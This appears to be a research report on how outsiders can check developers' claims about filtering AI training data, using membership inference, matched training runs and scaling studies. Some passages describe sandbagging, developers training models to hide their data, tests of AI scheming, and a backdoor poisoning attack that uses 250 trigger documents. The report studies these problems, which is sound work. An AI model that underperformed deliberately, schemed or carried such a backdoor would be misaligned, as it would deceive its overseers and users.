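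With that twin as the reference, the AUC was 0.767 for documents that the model had seen once. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of them. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised that to 31.4%, although Banaei and colleagues added this analysis after setting their plan. Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test on the average difference had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of each pair.

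Suppose an outsider tests Larch's filter with 1,000 virus manuals that were all in Larch's raw data, and that the 3.8% and 1% rates apply. If Larch never ran the filter, the test flags about 38 manuals. If the filter removed every manual, the test flags about 10, all by mistake. If the filter caught 95%, as Larch says, 50 manuals got through and the test flags about 11. Chance alone moves a count of 10 by about 3 in either direction, so the outsider could tell if Larch never ran the filter, but couldn't tell a filter that caught 95% from a perfect one. Averaging scores works better than counting flags, but it has the same problem. If only one manual in 20 got through, the average effect is 20 times smaller, and the outsider would need roughly 400 times as many pairs, about 5,000 instead of 13.

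Even these results depend on reference models that outsiders rarely have. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of guessing. The group test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, but only 14 when it was a second official run with the data in a different order. An outsider could at best make something like that second run, which would take the developer's recipe, similar data, and a training run. The most effective form of membership inference therefore doesn't remove the need for outsiders to train models.

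The experiment also favoured the test in some ways. The inserted documents came near the end of pretraining, and those from the first part of that stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. Post-training, however, left 89% of the average effect intact. Repetition also helped a lot, and the test detected most scientific papers once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times.

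Training on related documents can cause false alarms. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some scientific papers also raised the probability it assigned to papers they never inserted. That increase was nearly twice as large as the additional increase for papers that were in the training data. If Larch removes its virus manuals but keeps ordinary virology, the model may still assign the manuals a higher probability. To correct for this, the outsider needs similar manuals that Larch certainly never used, and those may be hard to find.

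Outsiders can also prompt a model to reproduce its training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes tests of this on Evo 2 using bacteriophage and plasmid sequences, with no access to the model's probabilities. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is good evidence that the passage was in the corpus, but failure to reproduce it is very weak evidence that it was absent. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, yet the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Searching the corpus is far more direct, and EleutherAI and the software group OpenMined have demonstrated a way to do so without handing over the data.

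### Why a low score doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose again that Larch's model scores close to chance on the biology questions in WMDP. Larch credits its filter, but refusal training or weakness at biology could produce the same score. So could unlearning, which is training after pretraining to remove a particular ability. The model might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately giving wrong answers to questions it could get right.

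| Reason for the low score | Is the knowledge in the model? | What to expect from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before or during pretraining | Mostly not | Slow recovery, and only with suitable data |
| Unlearning after pretraining | Often, at least in part | Fast recovery |
| Refusal training | Yes | Fast recovery |
| Deliberate underperformance | Yes | Probably fast recovery, if the fine-tuning changes the behaviour |
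| A model that is weak at biology | No | Slow improvement |

The last column may help tell some of these apart. Maiwald and colleagues note that filtered language models have withstood far more fine-tuning than models protected by unlearning or refusal training. If Larch's model recovers after a few minutes of fine-tuning, an outsider has some reason to doubt that the filter was responsible.

Evo 2 shows the risk of relying too much on recovery speed. Its training data is public, so we know the developers excluded the viruses, yet its perplexity on some of them recovered in less than one processor-hour. If the data had been secret, an outsider might have concluded from the fast recovery that the developers had never filtered it. Slow recovery is ambiguous too, since a filtered model and a weak one both have to learn the subject. To interpret the speed, the outsider needs a comparable unfiltered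 model to see how fast it improves.

Looking inside the finished model gives outsiders only limited help. Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's internal activity, to predict the effects of viral mutations. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159, far higher than the model's own probabilities gave. They took this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge despite the filter. But they also ran the probe on Llama 3.1, a text model not built for DNA, and Evo 2's score was only 53% higher than Llama's, which was therefore about 0.10. Roughly two-thirds of the Evo 2 probe's score may thus have come from the examples used to train the probe. The rest may reflect general biology that Evo 2 learned from harmless genomes, which a filter for viruses would not remove.

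A dishonest developer makes all of this harder. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that outsiders' methods for detecting training data can fail if the developer has fine-tuned the model to avoid revealing that data. Larch could likewise train its model to fail WMDP, since the questions are public. Private test questions would make that more difficult, but they couldn't show whether a genuine low score came from the filter.

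### When an outcome claim is enough

People deciding whether to release a model may not need to know the cause. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune it to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so their scores probably understated what they could do.

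Neither question is about the data filter, and the answers would hold even if the filter had done nothing. For an open-weight model, what matters is what someone can get out of it after modifying it, so the fine-tuned scores matter more than the zero that came from refusals. The tests have to be demanding. Black and colleagues argue for evaluations designed to rule harm out, and point out that someone misusing a model can tolerate many failures. An average such as perplexity could look reassuring even if the model occasionally produces something dangerous. Tests of an open-weight model also have to allow for better attacks in the future.

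An outsider with only Larch's finished model can therefore check the outcome claim, as long as the tests are hard enough and include fine-tuning if Larch plans to release the weights. The outsider can only partly check the content claim. With enough suitable texts and a close reference model, they might show that Larch trained on a collection it claims to have removed, but they can't show that the corpus is clean. Evidence that Larch trained on the collection would also cast doubt on the process claim, but it wouldn't show whether Larch never ran the filter or ran one that worked badly. The outsider can't check the causal claim, because it compares two models and they have only one. Someone deciding whether to release this particular model doesn't need that comparison, but a regulator deciding whether to require filters does, as does a developer deciding whether to rely on the same filter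 next time.

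## What have outside researchers shown by pretraining their own models?

To compare a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text, somebody has to train both. Since 2025, several groups of researchers, most of them outside the large AI companies, have pretrained sets of models that differ only in their training text. They have removed text about biological weapons, medicine and viruses, added stories about well-behaved AI, and left out websites that refuse to let AI companies copy their pages. Their models are much smaller than the ones companies sell, so their results may not carry over to commercial models.

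### What a second model adds

If the two models in a pair of matched runs also get the same post-training, refusals and general weakness at biology lower both scores by about the same amount. Subtracting one score from the other mostly cancels these effects, and the remaining difference comes from the filter or from chance.

Even two training runs of the same recipe end with slightly different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. If σ is 1 point, a filter clearly did harm when the filtered model scores 20 points below the unfiltered one, but a 2-point gap may be due to chance. Researchers can only measure σ by repeating whole runs, which most outside groups can't afford. Their evidence is therefore better for large effects than for the claim that a filter did no harm, which usually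 depends on a difference of a point or two.

It is also hard to remove text without changing anything else. The filtered corpus is smaller, so the researchers have to train on less text, repeat some of it, or add replacement text, each of which is a second change.

### Removing text about biological weapons

O'Brien and colleagues built the filter described in the first section so they could train models on its output. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They chose that length because it was enough for the unfiltered model to score 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and they wanted to use the rest of their computing budget for filtered versions. Filtering the whole corpus took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

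They tested two strengths of filter. The stronger one skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in the final stage of pretraining. The weaker one used the classifier in the final stage and discarded 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier had labeled nearly half of the documents that the stronger filter discarded at that stage as safe.

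O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can do well on them without knowing any biology. They therefore made two stricter tests. The first dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. The second hid the options and compared the probability the model gave to each answer on its own. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the test with hidden options. On the 868 questions they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, pushed scores lower still. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of reading, common sense and knowledge of other subjects.

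Filtering did best when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training defences. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

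Ten thousand steps is a small obstacle, because anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more at little extra cost, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. Maiwald and colleagues later calculated that one such attack takes about 10 processor-hours, or $50, and concluded that anyone with suitable documents could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The documents may be harder to get than the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the WMDP datasets and questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for really dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

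To test whether filtered models could use information given in the prompt, the researchers had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering.

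The researchers also tried adding false information about weapons to the training data, thinking this might help more than just removing true information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, the opposite of what they wanted. They suspect that the biology-like text taught the models shortcuts for the test. A company that got this result in private would have had little reason to publish it.

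### Removing medicine word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried removing only the offending tokens from the training data. A document filter, by contrast, discards a whole article because of one bad paragraph. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology.

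They did this in two ways. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. In terms of the quantity that training lowers, each token gets a weight mₜ:

L = −(1/N) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and N is the number of tokens. The second way also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it at all.

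The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. To match the largest model filtered with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered model. For ordinary document filtering, it would need about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

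The figure of 7,000 is easy to misread because predictions improve very slowly with computing power. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown means that loss is about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown means that it is about 19% higher. The effect is still large by ordinary standards. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" in reply to a user. They scored slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology and about the same on other subjects.

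Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the lost ability. Their largest model with placeholders needed about 13 times as many tokens as a model that had gone through unlearning. With document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as with unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had reported more than ten times as many for document filtering. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and post-training methods, and they defined recovery differently. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues looked at test answers. Until someone runs both measurements on the same models, a developer can cite whichever figure favors it.

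Document filtering had another drawback. When the researchers taught the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders learned to tell the two apart well, and it refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the comparison to models with 5 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to store each subject in its own part of the network, which a developer can switch off, but they also trained ordinary filtered models for reference. Leaving out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language hurt larger models more in those subjects and did little harm elsewhere. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models get better at predicting physics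 papers mostly by learning general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models improve increasingly by learning the physics, which a filtered model can't learn from other documents.

Roland and colleagues also provide evidence on the *Deep Ignorance* co-author's proposal to train a restricted copy of a filtered model on the removed material. It was unclear whether such a copy would catch up with a model that had the material from the start, but at 800 million parameters, a model that received a subject only at the end of training was about as good at it. But each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text, and they warn that the result may change with a larger share.

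They then left half of the training data unlabelled, so that the filter missed those documents. The filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, so the filter had achieved very little. Rathi and Radford found that developers can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all of the target material, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. In both experiments, the filter's success depended on how much of the target material it missed, and developers don't publish that number.

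### Removing viruses from protein models

Evo 2, the DNA model, has no otherwise identical version trained on unfiltered data to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of a different model. They used the design of ESM-2, which is trained to fill in missing pieces of protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on all the proteins and others with some or all of the viral proteins removed.

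Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely changed their predictions for other proteins. On a test of predicting how mutations change a viral protein, the filter had no statistically significant effect on models below 650 million parameters. It lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. A group that could afford to train only the three smallest models might well have concluded that the filter didn't affect this ability.

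Anyone filtering training data also has to choose how much to remove. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

But when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, the models recovered nearly all of their lost performance. The computing time cost less than $80, even for the largest model. The necessary data is mostly public, unlike the expert-made documents that an attacker would want for a language model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

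Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed fine-tuning on more data, relative to the amount they were pretrained on, before they recovered. Rathi and Radford found the opposite. The results may differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of training tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They also kept the weights, the removed data and the fine-tuning code private, because the finding could help someone undo a safeguard. That is a reasonable precaution, but it puts their readers in much the same position as Anthropic's. They can read a description of the experiment but can't test the models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and withheld only the text they had removed.

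### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Some pretraining safety measures add text to the corpus instead. The internet contains many stories in which AI deceives people or refuses to be shut down, and a model trained on them might learn to expect such behaviour from AI assistants, including itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models of the same size and design as O'Brien's, using one of his unfiltered models as the baseline. Three of the six authors, including O'Brien, work at Geodesic Research.

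The researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad choice for an AI in a difficult situation. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. They then compared four models. The first had ordinary training text, the second had almost no text about AI, the third had about 1% extra text showing AI behaving badly, and the fourth had about 1% extra text showing it behaving well.

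| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching extra text | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The model could have learned the answers to the first group of questions from the extra documents, which described very similar situations, with roughly 2,800 documents for each question. The last column therefore shows results for the second group, for which Tice and colleagues wrote no matching documents. The good stories helped just as much there, but the bad stories made no difference, so the evidence that stories about bad AI produce bad AI is weaker.

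Much of the effect survived post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. The researchers suspect that it is easier to train a model out of bad behaviour it has already learned to recognise. Average scores on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 points in the models trained on good stories. That drop is hard to interpret because each run took about 20,000 processor-hours and the team couldn't afford to repeat any. The study's error bars only show how much scores vary with the wording of the prompt, not between training runs.

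The bigger limitation is that choosing between two written options tests what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. A model can pick the good option and still misbehave when it has tools and a long task. OpenAI studied this question in its own models in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where "midtraining" means a late stage of pretraining on selected text. The extra text helped in conversations, especially early in reinforcement learning, but did not broadly improve results on tests of whether AI agents scheme against their developers. In most settings, stories about bad AI helped as much as stories about good AI. That fits the odd post-training result from Tice and colleagues, and suggests that the benefit comes from making a model familiar with the subject, whichever way the stories end.

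*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily later training can undo the effect. The researchers took existing open-weight models, the largest with 110 billion parameters, and trained them further on documents about an imaginary shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship, in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter. On later choices where profit and the charter conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. Both versions still described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so an outsider who only asked them about their values would have missed the change.

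This conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that the effect persists, though the two experiments tested it differently. Tice and colleagues post-trained their models mainly on ordinary conversations and instructions. The safety examples in that data mostly covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than AI scheming, so they probably did little to contradict the good stories. The 164 examples contradicted them directly. Whether the benefit survives in a commercial model therefore depends on the developer's post-training data, which outsiders can't see. Baines and colleagues note that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

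Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good stories only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, that model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model that had the stories throughout. Outsiders can therefore avoid the cost of pretraining by testing this kind of measure on an existing open-weight model. They can't test a filter that way, because the model has already learned from the text that the filter would have removed.

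### Why filtering works better on facts than on behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues noted that their success with biology didn't match earlier work on toxic language, where models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggested that the results differ because of what is being filtered out. Knowing how to grow a particular virus takes precise facts that appear in a small number of documents, whereas being rude takes no special knowledge, and a model trained without examples of rudeness may be worse at recognising and avoiding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

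*No Safe Dose* (2026) removed every picture that a safety classifier flagged, then trained image generators on the rest. The generators still produced unsafe pictures, 23.1% of the time in a version trained on real photographs from the web. The classifier may have missed some unsafe pictures, so the team repeated the experiment with stricter definitions of "safe", and the problem remained. Fine-tuning on only safe pictures made it worse. An image generator can presumably combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, whereas a language model can't easily work out a laboratory protocol that it has never read.

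The results from Tice and colleagues fit this only partly. Removing text about AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, but adding good examples worked far better. These experiments therefore give weaker support to a developer's claim that filtering improved its model's behaviour than to a claim that filtering removed knowledge of virology.

### Does leaving out data make a model worse?

Developers often object that filtering training data makes models less capable. Outsiders have tested a version of this argument for copyright, where companies have a strong interest in the answer. Many websites now use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to copy their pages. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from a corpus that included such pages and one from a corpus that excluded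 them. Excluding them removed about 8% of the text.

The average score on ten general tests was 42.5% for the model that ignored the requests and 42.8% for the one that honoured them. The second model's lead comes entirely from one test, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, it would be about 0.3 points behind. The gap is small either way, and the 5-point difference on that test illustrates how noisy such comparisons are. The researchers also removed every page from 1,158 news publishers, and the average barely changed.

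Medicine was an exception. Fan and colleagues restored the missing medical pages for the last part of training a model that had honoured the requests. After 1.7 trillion total tokens, this raised one medical score from 61.4% to 63.0% and another from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, one score rose by 0.6 points and the other fell by 0.4, so researchers who stopped there would have found no real loss in medical performance from leaving the pages out. The model trained without the restricted pages was also worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead.

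This suggests that a developer can leave out 8% of the web and lose very little general ability, at least in a small model. It is weaker evidence about safety filters, because they remove text on one subject, while the websites that opt out cover many. The medical result shows that a model can lose some ability in a field when the missing text is concentrated there. Anthropic's Jerry Wei has a similar worry, that broad filtering would make models less useful to scientists, although the losses here were small.

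After removing the *New York Times* website, Fan and colleagues also searched the remaining corpus for 50-token passages that matched its articles. The share of documents with a match had fallen by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. This matters for content claims because if Larch removes dangerous material by blocking a list of websites, copies are likely to remain elsewhere in the corpus.

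### Testing a method and checking a company

The people who ran these experiments had different degrees of independence from the companies whose claims they bear on.

| Study | Where the researchers work | Largest model | Support for computing or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | EleutherAI, UK AI Security Institute, Oxford | 6.9 billion | Processors from the cloud company CoreWeave for the filters; Isambard, a British public supercomputer, for the attacks |
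| Rathi and Radford | Anthropic and Stanford (Rathi); independent (Radford) | 1.8 billion | Anthropic's fellowship programme supported Rathi |
| Roland and colleagues | AE Studio, a software company; two of the 11 authors at Anthropic | 5 billion | Anthropic supplied computing for the runs at different sizes |
| Maiwald and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, SecureBio and others | 3 billion | Isambard |
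| Tice and colleagues | Geodesic Research, Cambridge, Oxford, UK AI Security Institute | 6.9 billion | Isambard and private donors |
| Fan and colleagues | EPFL and ETH Zürich, two Swiss universities | 1.5 billion | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre |

Four of the six studies used public supercomputers. Anthropic helped with the other two, so they aren't fully outside work. Its help seems unlikely to have biased them in its favour, since both were optimistic about filtering and Wei was explaining at around the same time why Anthropic had decided against it. Their results are some of the best public evidence against his pessimism. Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge with little damage to its knowledge of biology, and Wei thought that kind of separation would be difficult for weapons. Their task may have been easier, because the biology needed to make a weapon overlaps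 heavily with that needed to make a vaccine.

These groups all tested methods, but none checked whether a particular company had used a method properly, and it is easy to mistake the first kind of evidence for the second. Suppose Larch publishes a single sentence about its virus filter and cites *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that such filters work. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues showed that a carefully built filter removed a lot of hazardous knowledge from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the result would have been the same if Larch had never run its own filter. Even if Larch did run it, the filter might use a higher threshold or miss text in other languages, and Larch might have generated some of its training data with an older model that had extensive virology knowledge.

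Outside experiments are much better at testing general statements. If a company says that nobody can filter out hazardous biology without ruining the rest of a model, one good counterexample refutes the claim, and *Deep Ignorance* is at least a partial one. A failure to filter is less informative, because if a university group builds a virus filter that does nothing, Larch can reply that its own classifier is better, and it may be right.

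Larch could narrow the gap by publishing more about its filter. With the code and threshold, a university could run the same filter on a public corpus, train a matched pair of models and find out what the filter does to a model of that size. It would still have to trust Larch's claim to have run the same code on its own data. At present, outsiders can rarely do even this much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' model cards often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to do it, which makes it difficult to compare methods precisely.

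## Do results from small training runs hold for frontier models?

The largest model in the outside filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues trained theirs with less than 1% of the processor-hours that Reflection spent on pretraining Beam. If results from small models hold for frontier models, the most capable ones that companies build, outsiders can test a filter without a company's computing power. If the results don't carry over at all, a university's experiment is no evidence about a commercial model. The case for giving outsiders more computing power holds only if a filter's effect changes with model size and follows a trend that runs at several moderate sizes can reveal.

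### Fitting a curve to a filter's effect

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computing used to train it. The best-known scaling laws predict loss, the quantity that training lowers, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Loss L falls roughly as a power of the computing C, L = aC^(−b), which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers can therefore fit the line to a few small models and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing.

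Researchers would fit a scaling law to a filter's effect by training a matched pair of models at each of several sizes, plotting the gap between their scores against size, and extending the curve. This is harder than predicting loss because the gap is a difference between two noisy scores, and nobody knows what shape the curve should have.

Suppose a university tests a virus filter like Larch's at five model sizes and records how many points the filter takes off a test score. All the numbers in this example are invented.

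| Parameters | Measured gap | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 billion | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 billion | 10.4 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 4 billion | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| 8 billion | 13.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| 512 billion | not measured | 26.0 | 1.2 |

If x is the number of doublings from 1 billion parameters, curve A is 8 + 2x and curve B is 8.4 + 2.8x − 0.4x². At every measured size, both curves miss the measured result by the same amount, never more than 0.4 points, which is well within the noise if scores vary by a point between runs. At 512 billion parameters, curve A predicts that the filter lowers the score by 26 points, while curve B predicts a drop of only 1.2 points.

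Curve B peaks at about 11 billion parameters, just above the largest model the university trained. One more pair at 32 billion would probably show which curve is right, since curve A predicts a gap of 18 points there and curve B predicts 12.4. But if the training text grows in proportion to the model, that pair would take about 16 times as much computing as the pair at 8 billion.

König and colleagues also argue, more generally, that small experiments alone can't show that their results extend to large models, so somebody has to check at a larger size. Researchers who announce a scaling law are usually claiming that their results do extend.

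### Evidence that filters work better on larger models

EleutherAI and Geodesic Research lacked the computing power for a scaling study of filtering and don't appear to have published one by early December 2026. Roland and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues have published such studies, and all found larger effects in larger models. Roland and colleagues ran the most extensive study, with seven model sizes up to 5 billion parameters, but they trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and they warn that they haven't verified the trend at frontier scale.

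In the protein results, the growth comes from the unfiltered models, which had more to learn from and so improved more with size than the filtered ones. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it.

Some of the reported growth may come from expressing the effect as lost computing, as both Roland and colleagues and Rathi and Radford do. Suppose again that loss falls as C^(−0.05), and that a filter adds 0.3 to it at every size. When the unfiltered model's loss is 4, an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with about a quarter of the computing, because (4.3/4)^20 is about 4. When the unfiltered loss is 3, it would need only about a seventh. The filter seems stronger, although it still adds 0.3 to the loss. This can't be the whole explanation, since Maiwald and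 colleagues compared scores directly and the gaps still grew.

A fourth study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), is less encouraging. It removed the 20% of a web corpus most related to medicine and trained models at four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.39, 1.24, 1.37 and 1.27 at the four sizes, showing no trend. The filter also did not become harder to undo as models grew. Fine-tuning restored the smallest model's ability to predict medical text after 130,000 tokens and the largest model's after 100,000, even though the largest had pretrained on nine times as much text. In the protein models, by contrast, recovery took more data as size increased.

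Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to test an addition to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With this addition, undoing the filter took three to four times as many fine-tuning tokens at the two smallest model sizes, and 20 times as many at the largest, even with a gentler setting. A group that could train only the small models might have dropped the idea as a modest improvement. Glarou and Jaggi limit their claims to models of about a billion parameters and to medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

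### Reasons the effect might shrink

A larger model may infer what the filter removed. The filtered protein models did this to some extent, improving 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral mutations as they grew (confidence interval 13% to 60%). When Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved and stayed well ahead.

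Harmless data can therefore bring back part of a missing ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passes a practical filter. Small language models are poorly suited to studying this because they can barely reason. A frontier model can reason through a problem for many pages, and testing a pair of billion-parameter models can't show whether that would be enough to reconstruct a missing laboratory step.

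The other worry is that every filter misses some documents, and larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering's effect might grow with model size and then shrink, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter missed. They call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters.

The existing trends provide little evidence about how filtering errors would affect frontier models. In their scaling runs, Roland and colleagues treated every document's label as correct, so their filter missed nothing it was supposed to catch. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time, and the effect of filtering still grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they deliberately added errors in experiments on models of up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase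 made an accurate filter much less effective.

Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its data, so small experiments may overstate how well the classifier works, as well as the filter.

Models can also start learning facts abruptly as they get larger. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. Models below a critical size memorised almost none of the biographies, while larger ones memorised most of them. The critical size depended predictably on the proportion of biographies in the text. A jump like this could make a small filtering experiment understate or overstate the filter's effect at larger scale. If the filtered and unfiltered models are both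 below the threshold, neither knows the removed facts, so the filter appears to do nothing. A much larger filtered model might cross a threshold of its own and learn the facts from documents the filter missed.

### How 250 documents overturned an assumption

The best evidence on how model size affects learning from rare documents comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text on the web, hoping a developer will train on it. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, so large models looked hard to attack.

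Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

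At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

An experiment with one model size and one amount of data could not have shown whether the number of documents or their percentage of the training text matters. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text. If the percentage mattered, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

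Insiders and outsiders divided the work. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute ran the experiments that led to the hypothesis. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zürich, designed and ran the 72 pretraining runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute did most of the smaller experiments. In some of these, the team resumed training an open 6.9-billion-parameter model from a public checkpoint, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage. This resembles a commissioned run, except that an Anthropic researcher designed the most expensive part.

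*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies the result to filters and concludes that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers. Larch's classifier, for example, misses 10,000 virus manuals, or one in twenty. If Larch's next corpus is ten times as large and contains ten times as many manuals, the same classifier will miss 100,000. If the number of manuals the model learns from is what matters, Larch will have to catch 99.5% of them to keep that number at 10,000.

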